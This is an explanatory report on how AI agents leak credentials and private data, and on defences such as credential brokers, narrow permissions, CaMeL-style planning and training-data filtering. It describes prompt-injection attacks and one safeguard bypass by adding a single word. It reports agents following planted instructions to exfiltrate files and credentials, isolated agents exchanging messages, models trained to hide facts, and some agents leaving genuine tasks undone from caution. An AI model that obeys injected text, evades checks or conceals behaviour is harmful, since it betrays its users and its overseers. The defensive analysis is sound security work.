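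Getting 41 per cent of the digits right falls far short of recovering an eight-digit number, but it still helps an attacker guess it. In its best case on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the decoder always got the first digit right, which alone reduces the possibilities from 100 million to 10 million.

### How avoiding a number can reveal it

Fairoze and colleagues propose that a model leaks a protected number because it avoids writing it. They call this avoidance *suppression*. Suppose the secret is 42, and a model asked for random two-digit numbers picks evenly from 00 to 99 but never picks 42. After 200 numbers, an observer would learn little, because about 13 other values would also be missing by chance. After 1,000 numbers, 42 would almost certainly be the only one missing.

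Real models choose some numbers more often than others even when there is no secret, so the decoder has to learn a particular model's usual pattern of answers before it can detect the effect of a protected value.

Several results support this explanation:

- The models that avoided the secret most also tended to leak most, with a rank correlation of 0.95 across the eight.
- When the context window held several numbers of the same length, the decoder could recover only the one the model had to protect.
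- Stronger instructions often caused larger leaks. On Claude Opus 4.6, the decoder got 64 per cent of digits right when a long, formal policy protected a two-digit secret, but only 5 per cent when the instruction was a single short line.

The correlation comes mainly from the gap between models that leaked and models that did not. Claude Opus 4.6 leaked more than GPT-5.4 although it avoided the secret slightly less. The comparison of instructions also has a weakness, because the researchers trained the decoder on one standard instruction and used it on all the others. The short instruction may have produced a different kind of leak that this decoder could not read. That possibility cannot explain why the formal policy leaked more than the standard instruction, for which the decoder got 43 per cent of digits right. But the test used only ten secrets, and the wording made little difference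 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A further experiment suggests that suppression is only part of the cause. The researchers gave models a one-digit secret, had them answer 178 real chatbot requests, and deleted every digit from the answers. A decoder that used only the remaining text still recovered the secret 61 per cent of the time on Claude Opus 4.6, against 10 per cent by chance. On GPT-5.4, the length of the answer revealed the most about the secret. Avoiding a number in a list would not obviously have these effects.

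If the main finding holds, a longer and sterner confidentiality policy could make a secret easier to recover. But a casual instruction might make the model more willing to answer a direct question.

### How far the leakage results reach

The headline figures come from conditions that favour the attacker. For each model and length of secret, Fairoze and colleagues report the best result from 18 types of request and several decoders. Requests for lists of numbers of the right length leaked the most, while creative writing and ordinary conversation leaked almost nothing. The attacker must also know which model the victim uses and how long the secret is. The model's instructions must single out a value to protect, since a general request for discretion gives the model nothing specific to avoid.

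Two models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, leaked much less. The researchers say that neither leaked more than chance for secrets of four digits or more. This may be slightly too strong for Grok, because they also report that the decoder got the first of eight digits right more than 30 per cent of the time for every model except GPT-5.4 nano. Still, the two show that a model can follow instructions to keep a number private without leaking much of it.

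The researchers tested all eight models in April 2026. xAI retired both Grok models in May, and the other companies have since released newer models, to which the results may not apply. The results also provide little evidence about long passwords that mix letters and symbols, because all the recovered secrets were short random numbers.

Results were weaker in a test with personal information. The researchers used an invented user's profile and tried to tell from Claude Opus 4.6's routine writing whether a particular memory, such as a health condition, had been in its context window. Their classifier detected 64 per cent of the memories that were present but also wrongly flagged about 32 per cent of those that were absent.

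The attack is cheap for what it can do. At August 2026 prices, gathering the answers for the four-digit attack on Claude Opus 4.6 would cost about $5,000. After paying this once, an attacker could use the decoder against any agent running on the same model, if he could get it to answer his requests. A two-digit attack on one of the cheaper models would cost less than $10.

Fairoze and colleagues also tried a more aggressive attack on personal assistants whose files contained an invented nine-digit US Social Security number. Two models each received about 350 direct requests and disclosed nothing. The researchers then used prompt injection to make the assistants encode the digits in the form of their replies, and recovered the full number in 52 of 70 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude also wrote the number out openly in 69 of its 70 trials, so a simple filter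 might have stopped many of these leaks. Gemini never wrote it out, so such a filter would have missed its leaks.

### Agents that sign in to the wrong website

A user who gives an agent a password usually wants the agent to use it, so the agent cannot refuse every request for it and has to work out who is asking. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on this problem with fictional banks, shops, employers and other services. The agents received invented account details and could open web pages, sign in, fill in forms and, in some tasks, answer emails.

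About half the cases in the two main tests led to a fake or unsafe page, and the rest led to genuine ones. Some fake pages had an address that was misspelled or had the wrong ending, and others showed a certificate warning. The researchers counted a leak only if the agent submitted account information. In the *directed* tasks, the user asked the agent to sign in at a given address. In the *inbox* tasks, the agent had to sort through email without being told to sign in anywhere.

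A third set of tasks tested recovery. The agent received a phishing email (a message that imitates a real organisation to steal information) about something that really needed doing. To succeed, it had to ignore the false link, find the real website from the user's records and sign in there without leaking anything.

| Model | Directed: leaked | Directed: real task not done | Inbox: leaked | Inbox: real task not done | Recovered safely |
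|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.7% | 12.8% | 41.4% | 45.3% | 8.2% |

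Every model leaked secrets in both kinds of task. They leaked less when sorting email, but also left far more genuine requests undone. If Claude Opus 4.8 keeps a password safe by rarely signing in, its low leak rate does not show that it can tell a real website from a fake one.

Much of the leakage came from pages that had the correct address but no encryption, which would let someone on the network read the password. These made up an eighth of the unsafe pages, and in the directed tasks the models submitted information to between 81 and 94 per cent of them. Without these pages, the directed leak rate would fall to about 10 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 23 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. The agents' mistake on these pages was sending passwords insecurely to the right organisation, rather than believing an impostor.

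### Checking the destination and restricting the agent

All seven models leaked less when told to compare a page's address with the organisation's official one, and five also completed more real tasks. In the directed tasks, GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 72 to 22 per cent, and the share of real tasks it left undone fell from 25 per cent to less than 2.

Ahmed and colleagues gave the agents the official addresses only together with an instruction to check, so the addresses may explain the improvement as much as the instruction does. General advice to act safely, without the addresses, made little difference to most models in these tasks. An agent with only a warning can do little except hesitate, because it doesn't have the right address to help it tell a real request from a false one.

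More restrictive instructions had uneven effects. One policy for the inbox tasks allowed agents to enter the user's data only on an account's official website:

- GPT-5.6-luna's leak rate fell from 44 to 13 per cent, and it left 41 per cent of real tasks undone instead of 88.
- Gemini 3.6 Flash's leak rate fell from 17 to 6 per cent, but it left 88 per cent of real tasks undone instead of 31.

When the user sounded cautious, the five commercial models leaked in at most 3.1 per cent of the inbox cases but completed at most 4.2 per cent of the genuine tasks. Urgency had a less predictable effect. In the directed tasks, six of the seven models leaked less when told to hurry than when given a neutral request. This resembles Liu's finding that false deadlines had no significant effect, though here the urgency came from the real user.

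Agents rarely completed a task by a safer route. GPT-5-mini did so most often, in 27.7 per cent of cases, but it leaked in another 10.4 per cent and left the rest unfinished. Its success rate was 38 per cent when the user's records contained the full address of the sign-in page, and 17 per cent when it had to find the organisation's domain in an old email.

Claude Opus 4.8 never recovered, but it was more useful than that result suggests, because it flagged the suspicious message in 722 of 768 cases. Many people would want an assistant to do that, especially if they had never asked it to sign in to their bank. Similarly, the benchmark counts a real request as unfinished whenever the agent submitted nothing, even if it had a good reason to check with the user first.

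### What training an agent to refuse achieves

Refusal training will probably stop someone who merely asks a current model for a secret, and many attackers lack the money and skill to build a decoder. The 350 or so failed requests to each personal assistant are good evidence that simply asking rarely works, because an agent that revealed its secret once in a hundred requests would have had only about a 3 per cent chance of refusing them all. The evidence from the 160 earlier requests is weaker, since each model faced only 20. A model that revealed its secret once in twenty requests would still have refused all 20 about a third of the time.

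These calculations treat each request as an independent test, although the researchers used only five wordings. A real attacker can keep changing the wording until something works, at little cost. In the model from the first section, a robber threatening a cashier paid 10 to try for a prize worth 100. If an automated message costs 0.01 and the attacker knows that the agent has the secret, an attempt for the same prize is worthwhile if the agent gives in more than once in 10,000 times. An agent that gives in once in 1,000 times would have about a 63 per cent chance of giving in at least once in 1,000 attempts.

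More training against direct requests would lower that rate but would not by itself fix the other leaks. A model can refuse only if it recognises that someone is asking for the secret. An agent on a fake website is trying to do what its user wants, much as the Arend family handed over a wireless set because they trusted the man who asked for it. The decoder can work from ordinary answers that the secret has influenced, even if the model never discloses it. Training might reduce that influence if it taught models to write a protected number as often as any other. Fairoze and colleagues suggest a similar approach for short numbers but do not know how to extend it to all kinds of secrets.

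Developers can also keep some secrets out of the context window. An agent can sign in to a bank without reading the password if a separate program, called a credential broker, supplies it. That would prevent the agent from revealing the password, but it would not protect a medical record that the agent has to read to do its job.

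## AI agents that use credentials without holding them

If a credential broker holds the key, no message from an attacker can make the agent reveal it, just as no threat can make a cashier reveal a combination he does not know. The key never enters the agent's context window.

### One request through a broker

Suppose a user asks an agent to list the bug reports in a private repository on GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code. Products differ in the details, but the request goes roughly like this:

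1. The agent writes a request to GitHub. Where the access token belongs, it puts a placeholder such as "proxy-managed", which is the only value it has.
2. The request leaves the *sandbox*, the closed-off environment in which the agent's code runs, and reaches the broker outside.
3. The broker looks up the destination. If it has a token registered for GitHub's address, it puts the real token in place of the placeholder. For any other address it leaves the token out, and many systems block the request altogether.
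4. GitHub checks the token and returns the bug reports, which the broker passes to the agent.

The placeholder comes from Docker's *Credentials*, a guide to running agents in sandboxes on a user's own computer. Docker's software can also let an agent use a key for signing code or logging in to servers. Programs in the sandbox can request signatures made with the key but cannot read or copy it.

Checking the destination also protects passwords from many fake sign-in pages. The agents that Ahmed and colleagues tested had to judge whether a page was genuine, and every model sometimes got it wrong. A broker that has registered a password for a bank's real address would send a fake page only the placeholder, even if the page fooled the agent. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for how agents should sign in to services, likewise has trusted software, rather than the agent, choose the site.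 The broker would also have to require encryption, because some of the unsafe pages in Ahmed and colleagues' test had the right address.

A broker can also expose a key by inserting it in the wrong part of a request. Docker has an experimental option that replaces the placeholder anywhere it appears in a request to the right address. If that address belonged to a site with public comments, an attacker could trick the agent into posting a comment containing the placeholder, and the broker would replace it with the real key for anyone to read. Whenever possible, Docker recommends its ordinary method, which writes the key only into the part of the request reserved for it.

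A site's reply can also expose a credential to the agent. *Shell*, OpenAI's documentation for a tool that lets models run commands, includes an example that sends a dummy secret to a test site, which repeats back what it receives. The model would read the secret in the reply unless the broker removed it. OpenAI states that the model does not see the real values of secrets, so its broker presumably filters replies too.

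### Anthropic's managed agents and GitHub's workflows

Anthropic runs agents on its own servers for other companies. At first, the code that its model Claude wrote ran in the same place as the credentials. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an attacker using prompt injection therefore only had to persuade Claude to read its own environment. The attacker could then use the stolen credentials to start new sessions without the original session's restrictions.

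Anthropic now keeps credentials away from the agent in several ways:

- **Access set up in advance.** When a session starts, a setup program uses the customer's token to copy a code repository into the sandbox and link the copy to the original. The agent can then fetch and send changes without handling the token.
- **A vault behind a proxy.** Tokens for other tools stay in a vault outside the sandbox. When Claude calls a tool, a proxy identifies the session, fetches the matching credential and makes the call.
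- **A placeholder replaced at the network boundary.** Many command-line programs expect to find a key in the settings of the computer they run on. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* explains that the sandbox holds only a placeholder, and that Anthropic's system attaches the real key as the request leaves, if the customer has approved the destination.

A customer can change a key in the vault without restarting anything, because running sessions use the new key on their next call.

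GitHub took a similar approach to agents that do routine work on code, such as correcting documentation. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the company wanted these agents to have no access to secrets. Even the token for the language model sits in a separate proxy. Keeping secrets from the agents conflicted with their need for programs and files on the machine where they run. As a compromise, GitHub let them read most of the machine's files but covered selected folders with empty ones.

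A company that wants to keep credentials out of its agents' hands has to find them all first. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on a security design for healthcare agents, reports an audit that found credentials scattered through startup scripts and configuration files, some of which any user of the machine could read. The designers moved the credentials into a broker beside each agent. An attacker who took over an agent could still send requests through the broker but could not copy the credentials.

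These are mostly developers' descriptions of their own systems, which may not be typical. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on agent security, concludes that agent software still handles secrets in improvised ways.

### The test of Corvic's vault

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) report a test of one broker, Corvic Security Vault, on 27 September 2026. They work for Corvic AI, which makes the vault. They ran small programs inside the vault's sandbox and wrote down the expected result of each probe in advance.

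One experiment gave the sandbox a connection to GitHub, and the other a connection to FRED, an economic database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The 16 probes covered four main questions:

- Could a program use the key? It asked GitHub which account it was signed in to, without supplying a token, and GitHub answered.
- Could it find the key? It searched 20 system settings and 12 common file locations, and found nothing.
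- Could it send the key elsewhere? It contacted three test sites that repeat what they receive, and none of them showed a key. OpenAI's service rejected its requests because they carried no credential.
- Could it get another credential? Two addresses where cloud computers can often obtain one did not respond.

All 16 probes had the expected security outcome, but the FRED connection did not work. The vault put the key in a header, while FRED requires it in the web address, so the request failed with a missing-key error. The mistake gave no one a way to steal anything, but it would have prevented an agent from fetching data from FRED.

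The failure also weakens part of the security result. Kenney and colleagues point out that each test needs a successful call for comparison, because a sandbox with no working network would also leak nothing. The GitHub experiment had a successful call, but FRED never accepted one, so the FRED experiment cannot show that the vault withheld a key it could otherwise have sent.

The researchers tested their employer's product with a small, fixed set of probes that they chose themselves, and they say the results cannot support an estimate of how often the vault would fail. A real attacker would adapt. They also did not test what happens if a website redirects a request or if someone takes over an approved destination. The test is useful evidence that the basic mechanism worked with one service on one day.

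Kenney and colleagues also gave each of eight threats a score out of 25, before and after adding a vault. The score for a key pasted into a chat fell from 25 to 4, but the score for prompt injection fell only from 25 to 12, and the score for a connection with excessive permissions from 20 to 15. These scores are their own judgements, but they make sense, because a vault doesn't limit what the key allows its user to do.

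### Misusing a key without revealing it

Suppose Maria asks an agent to summarise a supplier's proposal, which actually comes from an attacker, and email the summary to her colleague Priya. The agent can read the shared folders at Maria's firm and send mail from her account, but a broker holds the mail password.

1. The agent opens the proposal. White text on the last page says that company policy requires a copy of the contracts folder to go to a certain records address before anyone summarises a proposal.
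2. The agent treats this as part of the task and opens the contracts, which it has permission to read.
3. It writes an email to the records address, attaches the contracts, and sends the request to the mail service with the usual placeholder.
4. The broker looks up the destination. This is the firm's own mail service, so it attaches the password.
5. The mail service delivers the contracts to the attacker.
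6. The agent sends Priya a good summary, and Maria has no reason to suspect anything.

The password stayed secret throughout, but the harm depended on who would receive the email, and the broker checked only which service would receive the request. Similarly, the gang at the Northern Bank did not need to take the keys, because the two key holders emptied the vault for them.

Computer scientists call this the *confused deputy* problem, after a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Hardy's example was a compiler, a program that translates code, which had permission to write to a protected directory so that it could record usage statistics. A user who could not write to the billing file in that directory told the compiler to save output under that file's name, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

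Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a similar attack on Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work. A malicious file in a user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder, and uploaded them to that account. The destination check allowed the upload because it was going to Anthropic, which Cowork has to contact to work. The attacker did not need the user's credential because he had supplied his own. Anthropic fixed the problem by rejecting any request to its service that did not carry the session's own token.

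GitHub's agents had a comparable weakness, although they held no secrets. *'GitLost' vulnerability let GitHub's AI workflows leak private repositories* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) describes an attack that the security company Noma disclosed in July 2026 and named GitLost. The attacker posted a bug report in an organisation's public repository and hid instructions in what looked like a request from a sales executive. The agent fetched a file from one of the organisation's private repositories and posted the text as a public comment. GitHub had safeguards against this, but Noma got past them by adding the word "additionally" to its instructions.

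### Narrow permissions and short-lived tokens

The agent in Noma's test could read private repositories even though its job was to answer reports in a public one. A need-to-know rule would have denied it that access, so it could not have revealed the private file however a request was worded. Maria's agent could likewise have had access only to the proposal, or a mail connection that delivered only to colleagues.

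A broker can enforce limits like these. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes that brokers grant agents narrowly defined actions instead of general use of a key. GitHub's system lets the person who sets up an agent choose which kinds of change it may make and how many, such as at most three proposed code changes per run. In the model from the first section, such limits reduce v, the value of the prize, because an attacker who takes over the agent gets less.

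Limits must be quite specific to help. *ToolFence* (2026), another design for controlling what agents do, is partly a response to attacks in which the agent uses a permitted tool but the attacker changes an important detail. A rule that let Maria's agent email only Priya would have stopped the theft, but general permission to send email would not have.

Narrow permissions also depend on someone foreseeing what an agent could do with them. Anthropic points out that anyone who gives an agent a limited token is assuming the agent cannot find a harmful use for it, and that this assumption becomes less safe as Claude improves. The company therefore keeps even limited tokens out of the sandbox.

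If a token leaks, an early expiry limits the damage. On average, a key that lasts a year has six months left when someone steals it, while a token that lasts an hour has thirty minutes. Like the addresses that captured resistance members knew, the token soon loses its value. Claude Cowork gives each session its own token, which has fewer permissions than the user's and which Anthropic can cancel without signing the user out.

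Expiry would not have helped Maria, because the agent sent the contracts within seconds, while its access was still valid. Short-lived tokens protect against someone copying a credential to use later, but they do little to stop someone from getting the agent to use it immediately.

### Delays and human approval

Unlike a robber waiting for a time-delay lock to open, the attacker who wrote the proposal is nowhere near Maria's office and loses nothing by waiting. Holding every outgoing email for half an hour would therefore hardly deter him, and it would protect the contracts only if someone looked at the email in that time.

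GitHub's agents can read the repository while they work, but the system stores any changes they want to make until they have finished. Fixed programs then check the type and number of changes, remove unwanted content such as web links, and search for secrets. Keys are fairly easy to find because they have recognisable formats, but a paragraph from a confidential contract is harder to detect because it looks like ordinary text.

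A person could recognise the contract, but Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, paid less attention to each permission request as they saw more of them. They approved about 93 per cent of requests, though this figure alone does not prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless. Anthropic responded by building a sandbox in which the agent could do most things without asking, which cut the number of requests by 84 per cent.

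Approval seems most useful when it is reserved for a few risky actions. If Maria has to approve every file her agent opens, she will probably also approve an email that sends attachments to an unfamiliar address. If the agent asks her only before sending attachments outside the firm, she may well notice the address. The broker, rather than the agent, should write the approval request and list the recipient and attachments, because an agent that has been deceived might describe the email as a routine copy for the records department.

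*Agent Authenticator* proposes that a person sign a mandate stating what the agent may do, and approve particular actions on a separate device. Its records would link each action to the person who authorised it. The scheme would make it much harder to misuse the agent unnoticed, but it brings back the risk of coercion, because the person who can approve a large payment is a knowledge holder who, unlike the agent, can be hurt.

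### Authorising actions outside the model

Maria's agent read the attacker's text and then decided what to do next. *CaMeL*, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates the two jobs. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a clear account of it. For Maria's request, it would work like this:

1. A *privileged* model sees only her request. It writes a short program: read the proposal, get a summary, send the summary to Priya.
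2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and makes the calls to the file and mail services.
3. A *quarantined* model reads the proposal and writes the summary. It has no tools, so it cannot open the contracts or send anything.
4. The interpreter stores the summary without showing it to the privileged model, and emails it to Priya.

The hidden instruction reaches only the quarantined model. The attacker might corrupt the summary but cannot add a step to the program, which was complete before the proposal was opened.

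He could do more if Maria had asked the agent to send contracts to the address in the proposal, because he would then control the address. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and the people allowed to read it. Before each call, the interpreter checks the labels against rules, one of which might forbid sending private files to an address from an outside document.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) formalize this mathematically. In their system, changing data labelled untrusted cannot change any value that passes a test for being trusted. They also found a gap in CaMeL's interpreter. For example, a program might set "urgent" to "no" and change it to "yes" if the proposal contains a deadline. If there is no deadline, the value stays "no" and may keep its trusted label, even though the attacker determined it by leaving the deadline out.

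CaMeL applies its rules only when the program reaches each call. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds a check before anything runs. In one example, a security agent must get approval from an incident response team before disconnecting a computer from the network. With CaMeL, the agent might spend a long time analysing an alert before the system detects that the plan lacks the approval step. CaMeLoT maps every path the program could take and looks for one that reaches the disconnection without approval. If it finds one, it rejects the plan and gives that path to the privileged model, which can add the missing step. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans.

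These designs make agents less useful because the agents have to plan before they have read anything. If Maria asks her agent to do whatever the supplier's email requests, the privileged model cannot plan the steps, because they depend on what the email says. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on industrial maintenance tasks for teams of agents. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. ToolFence lets an agent gain new permissions during a task if the reason for them comes from a trusted source. In its designers' own comparison, it adds far less overhead than CaMeL.

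### Several agents as separate key holders

A bank can require two people to open a vault, and a firm might similarly try dividing access between two agents. Only one could read the contracts, and only the other could send email. Neither could leak a contract alone, but they would have to exchange information to do any useful work.

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed how this can go wrong with three agents that each used CaMeL. One read a database, one sent messages, and the third coordinated the other two. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

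The database agent passed the planted text on as data, and the coordinator included it in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated everything in the request as the user's wishes, so it sent the summary to both Julie and the outside address. Each agent had followed its own rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*, because text that one agent treats as untrusted becomes trusted when it reaches the next.

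They also prove that in any team with at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted text, some user request will let that text shape an agent's plan. The proof assumes only that users can make fairly ordinary requests, such as passing one tool's result to another agent.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The coordinator tells the messaging agent to send a summary to Julie and attaches the summary as a value that the agent's privileged model cannot read. They tested 949 attacks on each of five models:

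| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All the attacks that got past CaMeL in the individual agents were cases of boundary laundering. The results are less informative about newer models, because GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may be due to the attacks in their benchmark, and that stronger attacks have beaten every leading model in other research.

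A firm could instead give two agents the same information and require both to approve an action, like a 2-of-2 threshold. This helps only if the agents make different mistakes, and copies of one model may make the same ones. In a February 2026 security exercise, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a prompt to run in Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the same prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

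This was only one prompt, so it does not show how often attacks work, but it suggests that an attack that succeeds on one copy of a model will usually succeed on another. Suppose one malicious prompt in twenty works on a particular model 96 per cent of the time, as this one did, and the rest never work. A single agent would follow 4.8 per cent of malicious prompts. If a second agent followed the same share, but independently of the first, both would follow only about 0.2 per cent. If the second agent were a copy of the first, both would follow 4.6 per cent, so the copy would add almost no protection. An attacker can also test prompts on his own copy until one works.

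Agents built on different models may do better. If the attacks that worked on GPT-4.1 were unrelated to those that worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 9 per cent of attacks would have beaten both. The share could have been as high as 24.6 per cent if the same attacks tended to work on both models. Peters-Gill and colleagues do not report the overlap, but some is likely because different companies train their models on much of the same public text.

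Giving the second agent different information probably matters more. A reviewer that receives only the list of recipients and attachments never reads the instruction hidden in the proposal. The firm still has to make sure that the agents cannot communicate in other ways. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages with each other. For a simple decision, such as whether an address belongs to the firm, a fixed rule is a better second key holder than any model, because nobody can persuade it.

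### The broker as a target

A broker holds the keys for many agents in one place. Anyone who breaks into it may get every key at once, whereas an attacker who takes over one agent gets only what that agent can use. Kenney and colleagues cite a June 2024 incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications. The company detected unauthorised access to secrets that customers had stored for their applications, and advised them to replace their keys. The disclosure did not establish how many secrets the intruder had taken.

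Brokers differ in how well they protect stored keys. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) states that the company's vaults encrypt credentials and release them only in response to a signed request. OpenClaw, an agent that people can run on their own computers, keeps secrets out of the model's context but stores them unencrypted. Only file permissions protect them, so anyone who gains control of the user's account on that computer could read them. OpenClaw's documentation recommends a separate secret store for stronger protection.

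The broker's software can also contain mistakes. Anthropic found that widely used security components held up well across its products, and that the part that failed in the Cowork incident was a proxy it had built itself. Customers can also make mistakes in the settings. If they leave a credential unrestricted, the broker will attach it to a request to any address the sandbox can reach, according to Anthropic's technical reference.

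Whoever administers the broker may also be worth bribing or threatening. Kenney and colleagues did not verify who could get administrative access to Corvic's vault. Anthropic's system never returns the secret part of a stored credential, so an administrator cannot retrieve the key and hand it over. But if a broker lets administrators edit the list of approved addresses, a coercer could make one of them add an address he controls, then have an agent send a request there, and the broker would send him the key.

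The protections used for vaults also apply here. A firm could require two administrators to approve a new address, delay the change by a day, and notify other staff. Any one administrator should still be able to cancel a key immediately, since a coercer cannot steal anything with a cancelled key. He could still threaten to disrupt the business by having keys cancelled, so the firm needs a quick way to issue new ones.

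If an outside company runs the broker, someone who threatens the firm's staff cannot get the keys, as long as the staff cannot change the settings. But the firm is then exposed to pressure on the outside company, including from governments that can order it to cooperate. If a small business runs the broker on the owner's laptop, the agent cannot reveal the keys, but a robber can still force the owner to unlock the laptop.

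Kenney and colleagues recommend recording every credential's owner and permissions. A firm needs this record to replace keys when someone leaves. But a criminal could use it, like the Northern Bank's staff rota, to learn exactly whom to threaten, so the firm should limit who can read it.

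## AI models that never learned the sensitive material

A credential broker can keep a password from an AI agent, but it can't remove what the agent's model learned in training. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called *weights*, until the model predicts text well. Facts from that text are spread through the weights, so every copy of the model contains them.

An owner can cancel a leaked access token within minutes, but nobody can cancel a fact in a model's weights. Developers of *open-weight* models publish the weights for anyone to download and cannot recall the copies. Besides sending the model messages, anyone who has the weights can examine its internal calculations while it answers, or *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on text they choose.

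A developer can train a model to refuse questions about a dangerous subject, but the model still has the knowledge. *Unlearning* tries to remove that knowledge from the finished model, so that it would be unable to answer. With *data filtering*, the developer leaves the relevant text out of the training data, so that the model never learns the material.

### Secrets that developers train a model to hide

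Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tested how well a model can hide something it knows. They trained models to use a secret in their answers but not to reveal it, then had a smaller model, the auditor, guess the secret. There were three versions:

- **Taboo.** The model gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. The auditor had one guess.
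- **User Gender.** The model's answers assumed that the user was a woman, or in another copy a man, but it denied knowing. The auditor had to choose between the two.
- **Secret Side Constraint.** The prompt contained an encoded instruction, such as to reply in three sentences. The model obeyed it without explaining it, and the auditor had five guesses.

Only Taboo and User Gender hid a fact in the weights, because the encoded instruction was in the context window.

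The best techniques let the auditor write the opening words of the model's reply. Auditors using them succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time in User Gender and Secret Side Constraint. They did poorly in Taboo, apparently because training had strongly suppressed one particular English word, but did better when they asked for the word in another language. Examining the model's internal calculations also helped in most cases, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without calling up the secret, which leaves little for this method to find.

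The auditors had an easier task than most interrogators because they knew a secret existed and what kind it was. In User Gender, guessing would have been right half the time. The models had also learned their secrets in a single round of training, and a person might have uncovered some of them just by talking to the model longer. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tries similar techniques on models that were not built for an experiment and that their developers probably trained to refuse sensitive topics.

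Newer audits look for hidden behaviour as well as hidden facts. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 models with 14 kinds of behaviour that they do not admit to when asked, such as a secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator did best with tools that generated varied prompts, but its success depended greatly on how the models were trained. Models that learned the behaviour from invented documents were easier to catch than those that learned it from demonstrations, and better training against confession made models harder to catch.

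*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on all seven AuditBench models it tested. Its researchers chose those seven from thirteen because they clearly showed their hidden behaviour, so the method may do worse on subtler cases. Still, someone who has downloaded a model can try one technique after another without the developer knowing.

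### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning has mostly failed to survive fine-tuning. A common method called RMU disrupts how a model processes text on the unwanted subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) applied RMU to medical knowledge. The models at first became much worse at predicting medical text, but most of the effect disappeared almost as soon as fine-tuning on such text began.

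An attacker may not need text on the forgotten subject to recover it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that fine-tuning on separate, harmless material can bring back what a model had supposedly forgotten. One possible explanation, from *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), is that current unlearning methods mainly change the dominant patterns in a model's internal calculations, which further training easily restores. That paper's method targets weaker patterns, and the forgetting lasted longer in its tests.

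An unlearned model therefore seems to be in much the same position as Parfit's drugged house owner, who still remembered the combination.

### What Deep Ignorance left out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowledge would be harder to instill in a model that had never had it. Most of them worked at the research group EleutherAI or the UK government's AI Security Institute. They filtered biology related to biological weapons out of the training data, but measured the effect with questions about fairly harmless facts, such as which viral vector can deliver genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells.

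The filter worked like this:

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject.
2. Software searched all the training data for those terms. More than 90 per cent of documents contained too few to matter, and the researchers kept them.
3. The strong filter removed all the rest, which came to 8.42 per cent of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final stage.
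4. The weak filter was the same in the main stage. In the final stage, a small classifier checked the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless, so the filter removed only 4.96 per cent.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text. They compared the filtered models with an unfiltered one and versions protected by *circuit breaking*, which scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful text.

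The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the others. On ordinary multiple-choice questions they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, though circuit breaking lowered scores slightly further. Some of the remaining score may come from guesswork, since always choosing the longest answer would get 46 per cent on the original four-choice test. O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, but other clues may remain.

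Filtering caused no observed loss of general ability on tests of common sense, reading and academic subjects outside the filtered area.

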